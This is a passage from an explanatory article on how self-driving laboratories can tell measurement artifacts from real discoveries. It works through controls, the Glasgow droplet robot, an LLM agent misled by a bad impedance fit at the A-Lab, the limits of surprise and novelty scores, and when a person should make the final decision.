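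As with drift, reducible variance does not reveal the error in either case. After ten readings, the model's uncertainty about its estimate is 0.006 OD, but with the intermittent contaminant, the estimate averages 0.10 OD too high and varies by another 0.06 OD from one set of ten readings to the next.

Stable artifacts can inflate novelty scores because they can produce results unlike anything in the archive. For example, a contaminant might add a peak to a spectrum. If the search repeats the same recipe, the novelty score soon falls because the next contaminated spectrum resembles the first. But if the contaminant comes from a stock solution, its concentration changes with the amount of stock in each recipe. The search could then explore a range of outcomes that exist only because the stock is contaminated. Likewise, if software mislabels each disordered product as a new ordered compound,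 a search for new compounds will count each one as a discovery.

### What each check isolates

Repeating an experiment can expose an artifact if the repeat changes the step that causes the artifact. Each of the usual safeguards changes a different part of the experiment.

A blank goes through every step without the sample, so it reveals signals from the reagents, the containers and the instrument. *OSIRIS-REx Returned a Pristine Sample of Asteroid Bennu* (2026) reports that analysts of the asteroid material found several contaminants from their own laboratories. Often, one laboratory introduced a substance that did not matter for its own analysis, and a later laboratory detected it with a different method. The paper therefore recommends processing blanks alongside the samples and passing those blanks from one laboratory to the next. A self-driving laboratory with several instruments faces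 the same problem, although no algorithm chose the Bennu analyses.

The palladium case needed a negative control, a sample that should give no signal if the suspected artifact is the cause. The amine made without palladium was such a control. A blank would not have solved the case, because leaving out the amine would also have left out the palladium it carried. The blank would have been clean, and the amine would have seemed responsible.

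A positive control has a known response and shows whether a test can detect what it should. If Yu and Xu's group had added a known amount of the stable palladium compound to a clean sample, their metal test would probably have missed it, exposing the test's weakness. Another of Wan and Zhu's problems concerns a radiocarbon laboratory whose method of purifying bone made dates come out too old, which cast doubt on 208 earlier dates. Samples of known age can expose such an error.

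A laboratory can detect carry-over by measuring pure solvent straight after its strongest sample, or by repeating a pair of samples in reverse order. It can test for a contaminated reagent by switching to another supplier, since a new bottle from the same supplier may contain the same impurity. Repeating the measurement on another machine or in another laboratory tests for artifacts from the equipment and its surroundings. Laboratories testing the same well-mixed sample of the Bennu material found different ratios of phthalates, chemicals used to soften plastics. Differences in the sample could not explain this, so the phthalates must have come from the laboratories.

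An orthogonal measurement uses a different physical principle from the first method, so it is unlikely to share that method's artifacts. Some automated laboratories already make such measurements routinely. A referee in the *Peer Review File* for *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* describes three workflows that combine mass spectrometry with nuclear magnetic resonance, which identifies molecules by how their atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field.

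The second method must be able to distinguish between the competing explanations. In the palladium case, both of these techniques correctly detected the product, but neither could show what had catalysed the reaction. For the A-Lab's compound of lead, tin and antimony, elemental analysis would not distinguish the ordered version from the disordered one, because both have the same composition.

### Choosing checks for one suspicious result

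Suppose a robot screens compounds for their ability to catalyse a reaction with a coloured product, and compound X reads high in ten independent replicates. X may be a real catalyst, but the high reading could also come from metal left over from X's synthesis, absorption by X at the assay's wavelength, product carried over from the previous well, or a catalytic impurity in the solvent used for X. Carry-over can affect only the plain repeat, because every other check starts with clean equipment.

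| Check | X is a catalyst | Metal in X | X absorbs light | Carry-over | Impure solvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeat in the same order | High | High | High | High | High |
| Repeat with clean equipment | High | High | High | Low | High |
| Leave out X but keep its solvent | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Leave out the starting material | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Use X made without metal | High | Low | High | Low | High |
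| Use solvent from another supplier | High | High | High | Low | Low |
| Look for the product by mass spectrometry | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Present |

The plain repeat cannot distinguish between the five explanations, even if the robot runs it a hundred times. Three of the other checks together distinguish all five: leaving out X, using X made without metal, and looking for the product by mass spectrometry. If X is a real catalyst, the result will be low without X and high with X made without metal, and mass spectrometry will show the product. No other explanation in the table predicts that combination.

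The example assumes a single cause and perfectly clear results. For instance, if X contains metal and also absorbs light, the sample made without metal will still read high, and only mass spectrometry on that sample will show that the product is missing. The table also covers only the explanations that someone thought to include.

The laboratory then has to record the outcome correctly. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) distinguishes valid negative results from unreliable measurements and operational failures, such as a blocked line. If the software records all three as low values, the surrogate model will learn that good recipes are bad. If it attributes every unwanted result to the equipment, the model will lose real negative results it needs.

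## Telling an artifact from a discovery

Safeguards against artifacts can also remove real effects that nobody expected. Correcting for batch effects, for example, may remove a difference between two campaigns even if that difference is the most interesting thing in the data. Researchers at the University of Glasgow found such a difference while testing a curiosity-driven robot and investigated it instead of correcting for it.

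### The droplets that slowed down

*A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior* (Grizou, Points et al., 2020) describes a robot that studies moving oil droplets. It mixes four oils in chosen proportions, places four drops of the mixture in a dish of water and surfactant, and films them for 90 seconds. The drops move by themselves, probably because the dissolving oils make the surface tension uneven. Software then measures their average speed and, because drops can split and merge, their average number.

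The robot's curiosity algorithm, called random goal exploration, works as follows:

1. Pick a random combination of speed and number as a temporary target.
2. Fit a model to all the results so far.
3. Use the model to find the recipe most likely to hit the target.
4. Run that recipe, add the result to the data, and pick a new target.

The droplets cannot reach many of the targets, but trying to reach them leads the robot to unusual droplet behaviour. The rule does not reward error or surprise, so it does not directly favour noisy recipes. A falsely fast reading could still make the robot repeat a recipe for a while, because that recipe would look like the best way to reach every fast target. The repeats would then lower the model's estimate of its speed.

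At 27 °C, the algorithm covered 73% of the observable range of behaviour in 1,000 experiments, compared with 22.5% for random search. It needed 128 experiments to match the variety that random search found in 1,000. It also produced 395 experiments with droplets faster than 3 millimetres per second, compared with 29 for random search. These figures are averages of three runs, and the algorithm's coverage had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across runs.

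The discovery came from an earlier set of runs. In the third run of the curiosity algorithm, no droplets moved faster than 5 millimetres per second, although some had in the first two. The researchers, not the algorithm, noticed this. They checked the chemicals, the robot and the tracking software, and decided that the room temperature had probably changed. They could not confirm this because nobody had recorded or controlled the temperature, in this study or in earlier reports on the same droplets.

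The team then ran both methods three times at each of two controlled temperatures. Cooling the room from 27.0 to 22.6 °C reduced the number of fast experiments from 395 to 93 under the curiosity algorithm. Under random search, the number fell from 29 to 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

The data from Grizou and colleagues show that the effect was much easier to see with many fast droplets than with few. They do not establish the paper's conclusion that only the curiosity algorithm made the discovery possible, because three runs without a significant difference do not show that random search would always have missed the effect. Repeating one suitable reference recipe every day would probably have revealed it too, since in later tests the team could infer the room temperature from the droplets' behaviour with a typical error of about 0.7 °C.

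The follow-up explained much of the effect. In 15-minute experiments between 20 and 30 °C, the droplets sped up twice, and both peaks in speed were earlier and higher when the dish was warmer. Chemical analysis showed that the oils dissolved faster at higher temperatures. The first peak coincided with the rapid dissolving of one oil, pentanol, and experiments at different acidities linked the second peak to the chemical breakdown of another oil.

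### Noise in one study and the finding in another

*Automating the practice of science* calls a variable a nuisance variable if it is not of interest but can make an experiment less informative, and describes ways to design experiments that minimise the influence of such variables. But whether a variable is a nuisance depends on the question being asked, which changed halfway through the Glasgow team's work.

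Suppose a droplet's speed changes by c for each degree, and the laboratory records only the recipe. The variance of repeated readings is then

variance = σ² + c² × variance of the temperature

where σ² is the scatter at a fixed temperature. If the speed changes by 1 millimetre per second per degree, the room varies with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and σ is 0.5, the readings will have a standard deviation of 2.06. To a laboratory without a thermometer, all of this looks like irreducible noise. To a laboratory with one, temperature explains 94% of the variance and is the main result.

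Room temperature can also look like drift if it rises steadily through the day, or like a batch effect if it changes between campaigns, as it may have in Glasgow.

A standard correction could have hidden the discovery. If a control recipe had moved at 4 millimetres per second in the first run and 2 in the third, a laboratory might have doubled all the speeds from the third run. This would have removed the temperature effect from the data for recipes that responded like the control. But the Glasgow recipes responded in different and non-linear ways, so the correction would have been wrong by a different amount for each one. When a correction's errors differ consistently between recipes, the laboratory should look for a physical cause before applying it. The pattern only suggests such a cause, because an instrument fault, such as a detector that saturates at high readings, can also affect some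 recipes more than others.

### An agent told to pursue abnormal results

In Glasgow, people spotted the anomaly and decided what to do about it, but a language model did both at the A-Lab for air-sensitive materials, which operates inside a sealed box of nitrogen. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* reports that the lab made 352 samples in 53 days in late 2025, in a search for lithium chlorides that have the spinel crystal structure and conduct lithium ions well enough for solid batteries. The lab measured each sample by X-ray diffraction and by impedance spectroscopy, which records the response to alternating voltages at many frequencies. Software calculated the conductivity by fitting a simple circuit model to that response.

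People designed 89 of the samples, and three agents based on GPT-5 proposed the other 263. The abnormality agent looked for unexpected crystal phases, or for conductivities far from those of similar samples. It then suggested an explanation and an experiment to test it. The pattern agent looked for trends and extended them to new compositions. Late in the campaign, it was replaced by a version that chose from a list made by Bayesian optimisation.

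The team calculated the Shannon surprise of each result, using a Gaussian process trained on all earlier samples. The average was 1.83 for the abnormality agent, 1.61 for the pattern agent and 1.01 for the version with Bayesian optimisation. The team treated higher surprise as a sign that an experiment added more new information.

That does not follow, because Shannon surprise rises with noise as well as with gaps in what the model has learned. If the model's predictions were normally distributed with the right variances, a gap of 0.22 nats between the first two agents would mean that the abnormality agent's results were spread about 25% more widely. The extra spread could come from chemistry the model had not yet learned, but also from uneven synthesis or poor circuit fits.

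To separate these causes, the team would need to know how much conductivity varies when the laboratory makes the same sample again. The software prevented this by rejecting any proposal from the abnormality agent that repeated a composition at the same temperature, and any proposal from the pattern agents that repeated a composition at any temperature. The laboratory took two impedance readings of each sample, but these are technical replicates, so a fault in the powder would affect both.

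The Gaussian process also had only each sample's composition and temperature as inputs. An impurity visible in the X-ray pattern could therefore produce a high surprise score for a result that wouldn't surprise a chemist. The paper suggests that impurities, or ingredients evaporating at high temperature, may explain the abnormality agent's high score. A few extreme values could also raise an agent's average. The team capped surprise at 10, and in a group of 100 samples, three results at 10 instead of 1.5 would raise the average by 0.26, more than the gap between the first two agents.

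Learning progress, judged on samples the model had not yet seen, would be a better measure of information.

### What became of the anomalies

The rules barred exact repeats, so the abnormality agent followed up each anomaly by changing the composition or temperature. Three cases had very different outcomes.

In one case, a lithium iron chloride containing some indium conducted more than twice as well as the indium-free version, at 0.027 against 0.011 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm). The agent suspected that the cause was either the gaps left by missing lithium or a hidden indium impurity. It proposed a compound with the same shortage of lithium but no indium, which reached 0.043 mS/cm. This is good evidence that the higher conductivity did not require indium. It is weaker evidence that the gaps were the cause, because the laboratory made the new sample at 500 °C and the original iron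 chloride at 450 °C.

Another anomaly was real, but the intended spinel probably did not cause it. A compound of manganese, iron, yttrium and indium reached 0.140 mS/cm, although 29% of the sample was a second, non-spinel phase. The agent suspected that this phase was responsible, since it belongs to a family of known fast conductors, and tried several recipes to remove it. None removed it completely while keeping the conductivity high, so the paper concludes that the second phase probably carries most of the current. However, a related sample without iron reached 0.119 mS/cm, and the automated analysis classed it as pure spinel. This is evidence against the conclusion unless the software missed a minor phase, which the paper says sometimes happened.

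The third anomaly was an error. The table shows the results for the compound of manganese and scandium. The scandium share is the percentage of scandium in the two metals combined.

| Scandium share | Temperature | Conductivity (mS/cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 °C | 0.046 |
| 50% | 450 °C | 0.064 |
| 50% | 500 °C | 0.002, later corrected to 0.053 |
| 40% | 500 °C | 0.035 |
| 60% | 500 °C | 0.128 |
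| 55% | 450 °C | 0.042 |
| 55% | 500 °C | 0.144 |

The value of 0.002 came from a bad circuit fit, but the agent took it for a real collapse in conductivity. It proposed that manganese and scandium become ordered at 500 °C when present in equal amounts. To test this, it tried unequal amounts, and the compound with 55% scandium had the highest conductivity quoted in the paper. The error therefore led to a good material, but the corrected value removes the main evidence for the proposed ordering.

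The software was supposed to send bad fits to a person, but this one had an error below the threshold. In all, the team revised 13 of the 352 conductivities. In seven cases, the fit had passed the threshold but made no physical sense. In the other six, the software's default handling had missed a weak signal in the noise.

The mistake also persisted after it was corrected. The correction came after the eighth batch, according to the team's records, but the agent still quoted the old value when it proposed several samples that appear to be from the twelfth batch or later. One possible reason is that the agents read the data along with short notes that another language model wrote on every experiment, and correcting the value would not have corrected any conclusions already drawn from it in those notes.

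### Rules that decide what a surprise means

Some algorithms try to classify a surprise without asking a person or a language model. The simplest is an existing "surprise-reactive" rule described in *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It spreads its measurements evenly until one gives a surprising result, then measures random points nearby. If a set number of these in a row are also surprising, the rule accepts the whole group as real. If any is ordinary, it discards the surprising results as errors.

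This removes isolated flukes but gets two important cases wrong. A contaminated reagent affects all the neighbouring recipes, so the artifact passes the test. A real effect that occurs only in a narrow range may fail it. If the effect fills half of the neighbourhood and the rule requires all five nearby points to show it, the rule would discard the discovery 97% of the time. Repeating the exact recipe first would avoid this error.

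#### Mutual information surprise

Wang and colleagues propose judging a group of results instead of a single one. Mutual information measures how much knowing the recipe reduces uncertainty about the result. Their score is the change in its estimate, Î, after m new readings are added to n old ones:

mutual information surprise = Îₙ₊ₘ − Îₙ

An alarm sounds if the change falls outside

log((n + m)/n) ± √(2m log(2/ρ)) × log(n + m)/(n + m)

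where ρ is the accepted probability of a false alarm. A fall below this range suggests that the search is repeating itself, that noise has increased or that the process has changed. A rise above it suggests very wide exploration, less noise or a new kind of result.

The algorithm's response depends on what changed most. If the spread of the recipes changed most, the algorithm explores more or less widely. If the scatter of results for a given recipe changed most, it splits the data into old and new readings, continues with each set separately, and drops whichever set first triggers another alarm of this kind.

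In six simple simulations, the score moved in the expected direction each time, while Shannon and Bayesian surprise fluctuated or gave no clear threshold. In a larger simulation, sensors mapped pollution that spread and decayed, with a new source every 50 time steps. Adding the method to four sampling strategies reduced their average error by 24 to 76%. Dropping old data made sense there because the pollution really was changing. The simulation shows that the method can follow a changing world, but it included no faulty sensors, so it did not test whether the method can distinguish a change in the world from a change in the instrument. Both changes increase the scatter for a given recipe, so the method flags them in the same way.

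The method also conflicts with replication. In one of the simulations, measuring the same point 100 times pushed the score below its lower limit, which may trigger wider exploration. The same could happen when a laboratory repeats an anomalous measurement many times to check it.

The limits also work poorly for small campaigns. With 36 old readings, 12 new ones and a false-alarm probability of 10%, the random part of the limits is ±0.68 nats. If the laboratory sorts its results into ten groups, mutual information cannot exceed 2.3 nats, so only a very large change would trigger an alarm. Using far more groups than readings, as the published limits assume, does not help, because almost every reading is then unique and the estimate is close to log n even if the results are pure noise.

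#### Confidence-corrected surprise

Bayesian surprise shrinks as a model gains confidence, so a model with a lot of data may hardly react to a remarkable result. Confidence-corrected surprise compares the model's current belief with that of a beginner who has seen only the new reading:

confidence-corrected surprise = D(current belief ‖ beginner's belief after the reading)

Suppose 100 readings of a dye mixture average 1.00 OD, with a scatter of 0.02, and the next reading is 1.10. The Bayesian surprise is only 0.12 nats, because one reading barely changes the average of a hundred, but the confidence-corrected surprise is 14.3 nats.

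Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the J particle, which lived far longer than physicists expected for a particle of its kind. A model with strong priors about particle lifetimes would have barely updated after one such observation, but the corrected score would have been high. The example does not test the score, and their simulations do not include it. They warn that the score depends on what the beginner is assumed to believe.

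The correction is useful for flagging unusual readings, but using it as a curiosity score is dangerous. A contaminated well that reads 1.10 would score the same 14.3 nats as a discovery. If contamination kept recurring, the score would stay high however much data the laboratory collected, because the correction removes the effect that makes Bayesian surprise decline. Even a reading of exactly 1.00 would score 1.8 nats after 100 readings and 4.1 after 10,000.

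#### Novelty scores

Novelty scores, such as the one in Oak Ridge's INS²ANE method, favour results unlike earlier ones. *Accelerating Structure–Property Relationship Discovery with Multimodal Machine Learning and Self-Driving Microscopy* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that combines two scores. For the first, a model learns to predict from an image how unusual the electrical response at each spot will be. The second is high if the spot looks unlike every spot the microscope has already measured.

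The team tested the method on a film of perovskite, a solar-cell material. The microscope started with 10 spots and chose 200 more, recording how the current changed with voltage at each. The most novel curves clearly differed from the average. The variety of the data, measured as the average distance between all pairs of curves, rose for about 20 steps and then gradually declined, as expected in a limited area. The researchers then used another model and their own judgement to link the curves to features such as the points where crystal grains meet.

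Average distance is a weak test of discovery, because random noise also increases the distance between curves. The image score gives some protection by steering the microscope away from spots that look like earlier ones, however noisy their curves. But if the probe picked up dirt, every later curve could look new. An earlier comparison cited by Gong and colleagues found that novelty-driven search produced more varied data than random sampling, but it used the same kind of measure, so it does not show how much of the variety came from the material.

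### An order for follow-up checks

These rules can flag, accept or discard a surprise, but they do not identify its physical cause. To find the cause, the laboratory has to test specific explanations, and it makes sense to start with the quickest check. The table gives rough times for a laboratory like the A-Lab for air-sensitive materials, where a new sample needs about 76 minutes of handling and a 21-hour heating cycle.

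| Check | Rough cost | How an artifact may survive | How a real effect may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Re-analyse the raw data | Minutes | The wrong model happens to fit well | Someone tries new fits until the anomaly disappears |
| 2. Read the logs | Minutes | Nobody recorded the cause | A coincidence looks like the cause |
| 3. Re-measure the sample and a reference | Under an hour | The sample is contaminated | The sample has aged |
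| 4. Make fresh samples and measure them in random order | A day or two | The same reagent or program repeats the error | An unrecorded condition has changed |
| 5. Vary the suspected cause and run controls | Several days | Something else changes at the same time | The change misses a narrow effect |
| 6. Measure by a different principle | Days to weeks | Neither method can separate the explanations | The second method is less sensitive |
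| 7. Have another laboratory repeat the work | Weeks to months | Both laboratories follow the same flawed protocol | The protocol omits a necessary condition |

The best check to run next is the one with the highest chance of settling the question per hour spent. In the A-Lab's campaign, about 2% of the samples had conductivities from bad fits. If all of those looked abnormal, along with 10% of the other samples, about one anomaly in six would come from a bad fit. A five-minute look at the fit is then a far better first step than a day-long synthesis, even if the synthesis has a 50% chance of settling the question. Checking the fit would probably have exposed the false collapse in the manganese and scandium compound before the agent built a theory on it.

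The order should change if a sample decays quickly, because the laboratory must then re-measure it first. Searching the logs can also produce false explanations. If they contain 20 unrelated variables, and the laboratory accepts any link that would occur by chance 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one false explanation. The laboratory should therefore vary a suspicious variable deliberately before accepting it as the cause.

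A failed repeat is not enough to dismiss a result either, unless the laboratory knows the conditions were the same. If the Glasgow team had seen a fast droplet at 27 °C and repeated the recipe at 22.6 °C, it might have dismissed a real result as a fluke. It is safer to mark such a result as unresolved, keep it out of the model's training data, and record what differed between the two attempts.

The A-Lab could have run fresh repeats with a moderate loss of furnace capacity. Each furnace holds up to six samples that need the same heating, so one repeat per cycle would have taken at most a sixth of a full furnace. Over the campaign, the repeats would also have let the team measure the noise, which it needed to know to interpret its surprise scores.

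### Who should make the last decision

The strongest reason to leave the last decision to a person is that the cause may lie outside the data. The Glasgow algorithm had no temperature readings, so no analysis of its data could have identified temperature as the cause. In the A-Lab, people found the bad fits by looking at the spectra, while the agents received only the calculated conductivities. Narasimha and colleagues write that interpreting microscope data is still mostly a task for experts, despite progress in the leading AI models. The A-Lab team recommends that agents estimate how sure they are of their explanations and defer to people when unsure.

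There are also good reasons not to rely on people. They are slow, and a microscope that waits for approval after every odd spectrum loses much of the benefit of automation. They may examine unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, which biases the data even if every correction is right. They can also miss mistakes, as when they published the claim of a metal-free Suzuki reaction and approved the original A-Lab's claims of new materials. Finally, they can narrow a search before it begins. Grizou and colleagues acknowledge that by choosing speed and number as the quantities to explore, they may have introduced a bias that limits what the robot can discover.

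Decisions should be divided between the algorithm and a person according to whether a mistake can be undone. An unnecessary repeat loses the laboratory only a day or two, so the algorithm can run the first four checks by itself under rules set before the campaign. If it permanently excludes a region or announces a discovery, later experiments may never correct the mistake, so a person should make those decisions after looking at the raw data. A person should also inspect a random sample of the results that the algorithm classified as ordinary, because otherwise nobody will find the errors that happened to match the model's predictions.
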